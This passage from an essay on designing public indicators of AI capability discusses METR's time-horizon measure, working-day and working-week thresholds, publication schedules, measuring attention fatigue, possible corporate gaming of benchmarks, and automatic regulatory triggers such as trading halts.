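With the same slope, Opus 4.5 has a 44% chance, so the answer changed because the chance rose by about twelve points. Readers can easily misread even "half the time" as a coin toss on every task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

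A stricter rule would be to announce a yes only when the whole interval lies above the line. Opus 4.6 would not have met it. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the interval keeps its proportions, the lower end would climb from 5.3 hours to 8 in a little over two months, so the rule would delay the announcement modestly and lead to fewer retractions.

The next thresholds after the working day are the working week, month and year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a week, and that task length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach the week about 8 months after the day, the month about 7 months after the week, and the year about 13 months after the month. But METR based the week-long reading on a new suite in which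 the human times are mostly estimates, so the evidence for the week is weaker than it was for the day.

A release built from these pieces might open by saying that a model can now succeed about half the time on a task that takes a skilled person a working day. It would add that in 2023 the limit was tasks that take a person under four minutes, give the current doubling time, and say that these are tidy software tasks. It should also give a figure for messier work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 35% of its own research tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. By that measure, models still could not do a working day's task half the time, eight months after they could by METR's measure.

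### A calendar or a threshold

METR publishes when it has a result. Its tracker lists 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026 on which it added models, with one gap of a day and another of 72 days. A publisher could instead release figures on a fixed schedule, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does with the Doomsday Clock, or only when a reading crosses a threshold.

Carbon dioxide records show the problem with reporting on a fixed schedule. If the time horizon keeps doubling every few months, a new record each quarter is as predictable as the one at Mauna Loa each May. A report that is 99% likely to announce a record conveys an average of 0.08 bits of information. If the thresholds are about eight months apart, the chance that one is crossed in a given quarter is about three in eight, and a reader who knows nothing else would gain 0.95 bits from learning whether it happened. Readers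 who follow the trend could predict the crossing better and would learn less.

Publishing only at thresholds means long silences, which people may take for safety, and it leaves the timing to chance. On 5 November 2026, METR released its report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, when the American midterm elections dominated the news, as Mother Jones points out. A publisher could instead post the data every quarter without publicity and make a public announcement only when a model crosses a threshold. The publisher also couldn't choose a convenient moment for the announcement, since anyone could see from the quarterly figures that a crossing was coming.

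### Readings that fall and alerts that lapse

A number that can come down gives readers a reason to keep checking it. Attention to COVID-19 rose again with the omicron surge, while the terror-alert colour stayed at yellow for years and gave no new information. AI capability rarely falls, so an AI indicator that can fall has to measure something people can fix, such as how many of a company's promised safeguards are missing or how long outside testers wait for access to a new model. When a capability figure falls, it is usually because someone changed the method, as METR did in March 2026.

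The publisher of an indicator that can fall is also tempted to lower it by redefining a safeguard as complete, so an outside body should do the counting.

The terror-alert task force wanted raised levels to lapse after 15 days unless officials renewed them. That default made sense because the officials held the intelligence and could justify renewal if there was a reason for it. With AI, the company holds the evidence, and Mother Jones reports that access for evaluators such as METR depends on company policies. If an alert about a missing safeguard lapsed unless evaluators confirmed the problem, a company could end the alert by keeping them out. An AI alert should therefore stay in force until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, with a required review on a set date. This means some alerts will remain after the danger has passed.

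### An action for each threshold

Slovic thought that concern after the photograph of Alan Kurdi died down because people could see nothing more to do. Tornado warnings come with an instruction to shelter at once, and many people do so even where most warnings are false. The terror-alert notices mostly didn't include instructions for ordinary people during an orange alert. These cases suggest tying each threshold to an action, though none includes a comparison of the same indicator with and without a named action.

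For most readers, the useful action on AI is political. A release of the indicator could name the bill, hearing or consultation that bears on the threshold just crossed, and the government or company could state beforehand what it will do when that threshold is crossed. At the working-week threshold, for example, a regulator might require companies to give outside testers access before releasing a model.

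The drawback of tying a risk level to an expensive action is that whoever has to pay for the action has a reason to put off declaring the level, as AI companies already have with their own risk levels. A publisher who doesn't have to pay will report more promptly that the level has been reached.

### Estimating a half-life

Nobody knows whether any of these changes would keep an AI indicator noticed, but a polling organisation could find out by asking the same questions after every release. It could ask whether people have heard anything in the past two weeks about the length of task that AI can complete, how likely they think a disaster is, how they feel about it and what they have done. A researcher could count news stories about the release over the same two weeks. The window has to be the same each time because interest in any single story fades within days, whereas fatigue would be a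 weaker response to the tenth release than to the first.

Let A₀ be the response to the first release and A(t) the response to a release t months later. If the response halves every h months, then

A(t) = A₀ · 2^(−t/h).

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into a straight line:

log₂ A(t) = log₂ A₀ − t/h.

The researcher plots log₂ of each response against time and fits a line, whose slope is −1/h, where h is the half-life. Suppose four releases came at months 0, 6, 9 and 12, the spacing of the METR figures above, and that 40%, 30%, 24% and 22% of people had heard of them (these percentages are invented). The fitted slope is −0.075, so the half-life is about 13 months. If the responses grew instead, the slope would be positive and there would be no half-life to report. Given the excited press accounts of early 2026, one would expect growth among people who follow AI.

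A slow decline would take time to detect in surveys. With 1,000 respondents and a half-life of 24 months, a share of 40% would fall to about 37% after three months. The margin of error on the difference is about four points, so a change over one quarter would be too small to distinguish from sampling error, though a change over a year might be large enough.

The formula should also include a term for the number of doublings since the last release, because some releases carry bigger news than others. Separating the effect of bigger news from fatigue takes many more than four releases. Attention may also settle at a floor, as Downs predicted, instead of vanishing, in which case a simple half-life would exaggerate the long-run loss.

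Researchers should estimate a separate half-life for each response. If news coverage halves in 6 months and the share of people who have heard of the releases halves in 24, then newsrooms are tiring before their readers, as seems to have happened with climate change. If attention fades while judged risk holds steady, people still believe the danger is there but have stopped looking at the figures. Surveying the same people at every release would allow stronger tests. Researchers could show different groups the minutes, the doublings, the multiple of 2023 or the yes/no event each time, and compare the half-lives. They could also stop showing one group the indicator for two releases. If that group's response then recovered, it would be the first direct sign of habituation to a risk indicator in any of the cases.

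### Alarm, gaming and lost detail

Designing a figure to hold attention can look like manufacturing alarm, and Naam's comparison with company records supports that objection. If models can reliably do only minutes of ordinary work, a headline about a working day frightens people with a benchmark result that doesn't reflect ordinary work. Witkin notes that people who repost METR's chart often mean that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which the chart can't show. Fixing the thresholds and wording before the results are known would prevent anyone from picking the most frightening form afterwards. Printing the workplace figure beside the benchmark every time, even when it makes the news less striking, would also help. These measures don't fully answer the objection, since somebody still has to choose a working day over, say, a working hour, and that choice determines when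 the indicator causes alarm.

Gaming is the more practical worry. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were one to four hours long, the range the best models had reached in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell 40% when METR dropped the public tasks, almost entirely because the model had scored highly on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. A threshold makes the problem worse because a few tasks can decide whether a model crosses it. The incentive could also reverse, because a company that would like a high score for publicity would prefer its model to score just below a threshold that triggers costly duties.

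Private tasks, a wide margin around each threshold and a second independent measure would all make gaming harder. But outsiders can't check private tasks, so the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

A yes/no event hides the difference between 44% and 56%, and nobody should have to make decisions from it alone. This loss of detail can be fixed by using the event as the headline of a document that contains the rest. The terror-alert colours failed here because the public had no such document to read. METR's November report had a related weakness. It carried a striking headline, but Mother Jones reports that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence behind it as proprietary, and readers can't use secret evidence to correct a crude headline.

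### Rules that act without an audience

If public attention fades however an indicator is designed, the alternative is to rely less on attention. Slovic's case for institutions rests on this idea, and governments already use rules that trigger action when a number reaches a set level, whether or not the public is paying attention. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and did so four times in March 2020. American states extend unemployment benefits when their unemployment rate passes a set level.

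Both rules compare the present with the recent past, so, like human memory, they can miss gradual change. An index that fell 6% every day for ten days would lose 46% of its value and never trigger a halt. The benefits rule has had this problem in practice. Its standard version requires a state's rate to be at least 5% and at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. After the 2008 recession, unemployment stayed high for so long that states risked failing the second test while many people were still out of work, so in December 2010 Congress let them compare with a third year as well. An automatic rule for a slowly growing danger needs a fixed baseline even more than a chart does, because nobody may be watching when the rule fails to act.

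OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the nearest thing in AI, since it ties safeguards to declared levels. Anthropic has a written threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research by AI, but applying such a rule can be far from automatic. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the November report and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Naam describes a threshold at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. If that is the threshold, METR's estimate is very close to it, at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That estimate also covers the speed-up from all causes. METR attributes most of it to AI, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find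 that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and the company holds the evidence that might settle the question.

A trigger needs a number that outsiders can compute or at least check. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before the later stages that teach it to reason and follow instructions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes that companies can agree on common limits. But perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, because most of the progress in that period came from the later stages. GPT-5, released between the two, had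 a time horizon about 60 times GPT-4's, and a perplexity limit set in 2023 could have failed to trigger during all of that growth. Companies also split text into units differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

So an AI trigger would probably have to combine several measures, and lawmakers would have to update them as models change. That takes attention, though much less than expecting the public to react to every release. Downs's account suggests seeking that attention during a burst of public interest, because the institutions governments create then can last after the interest fades. A law passed in the weeks after a warning like Coxon's could require companies to publish the measures, as OpenAI says the law should, and could specify what happens at each level. The law would be vulnerable later, when few people are watching and the companies ask for a higher threshold. Even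 then, raising it would take a vote that someone has to defend, whereas a company that wrote its own rule can raise the threshold by itself.
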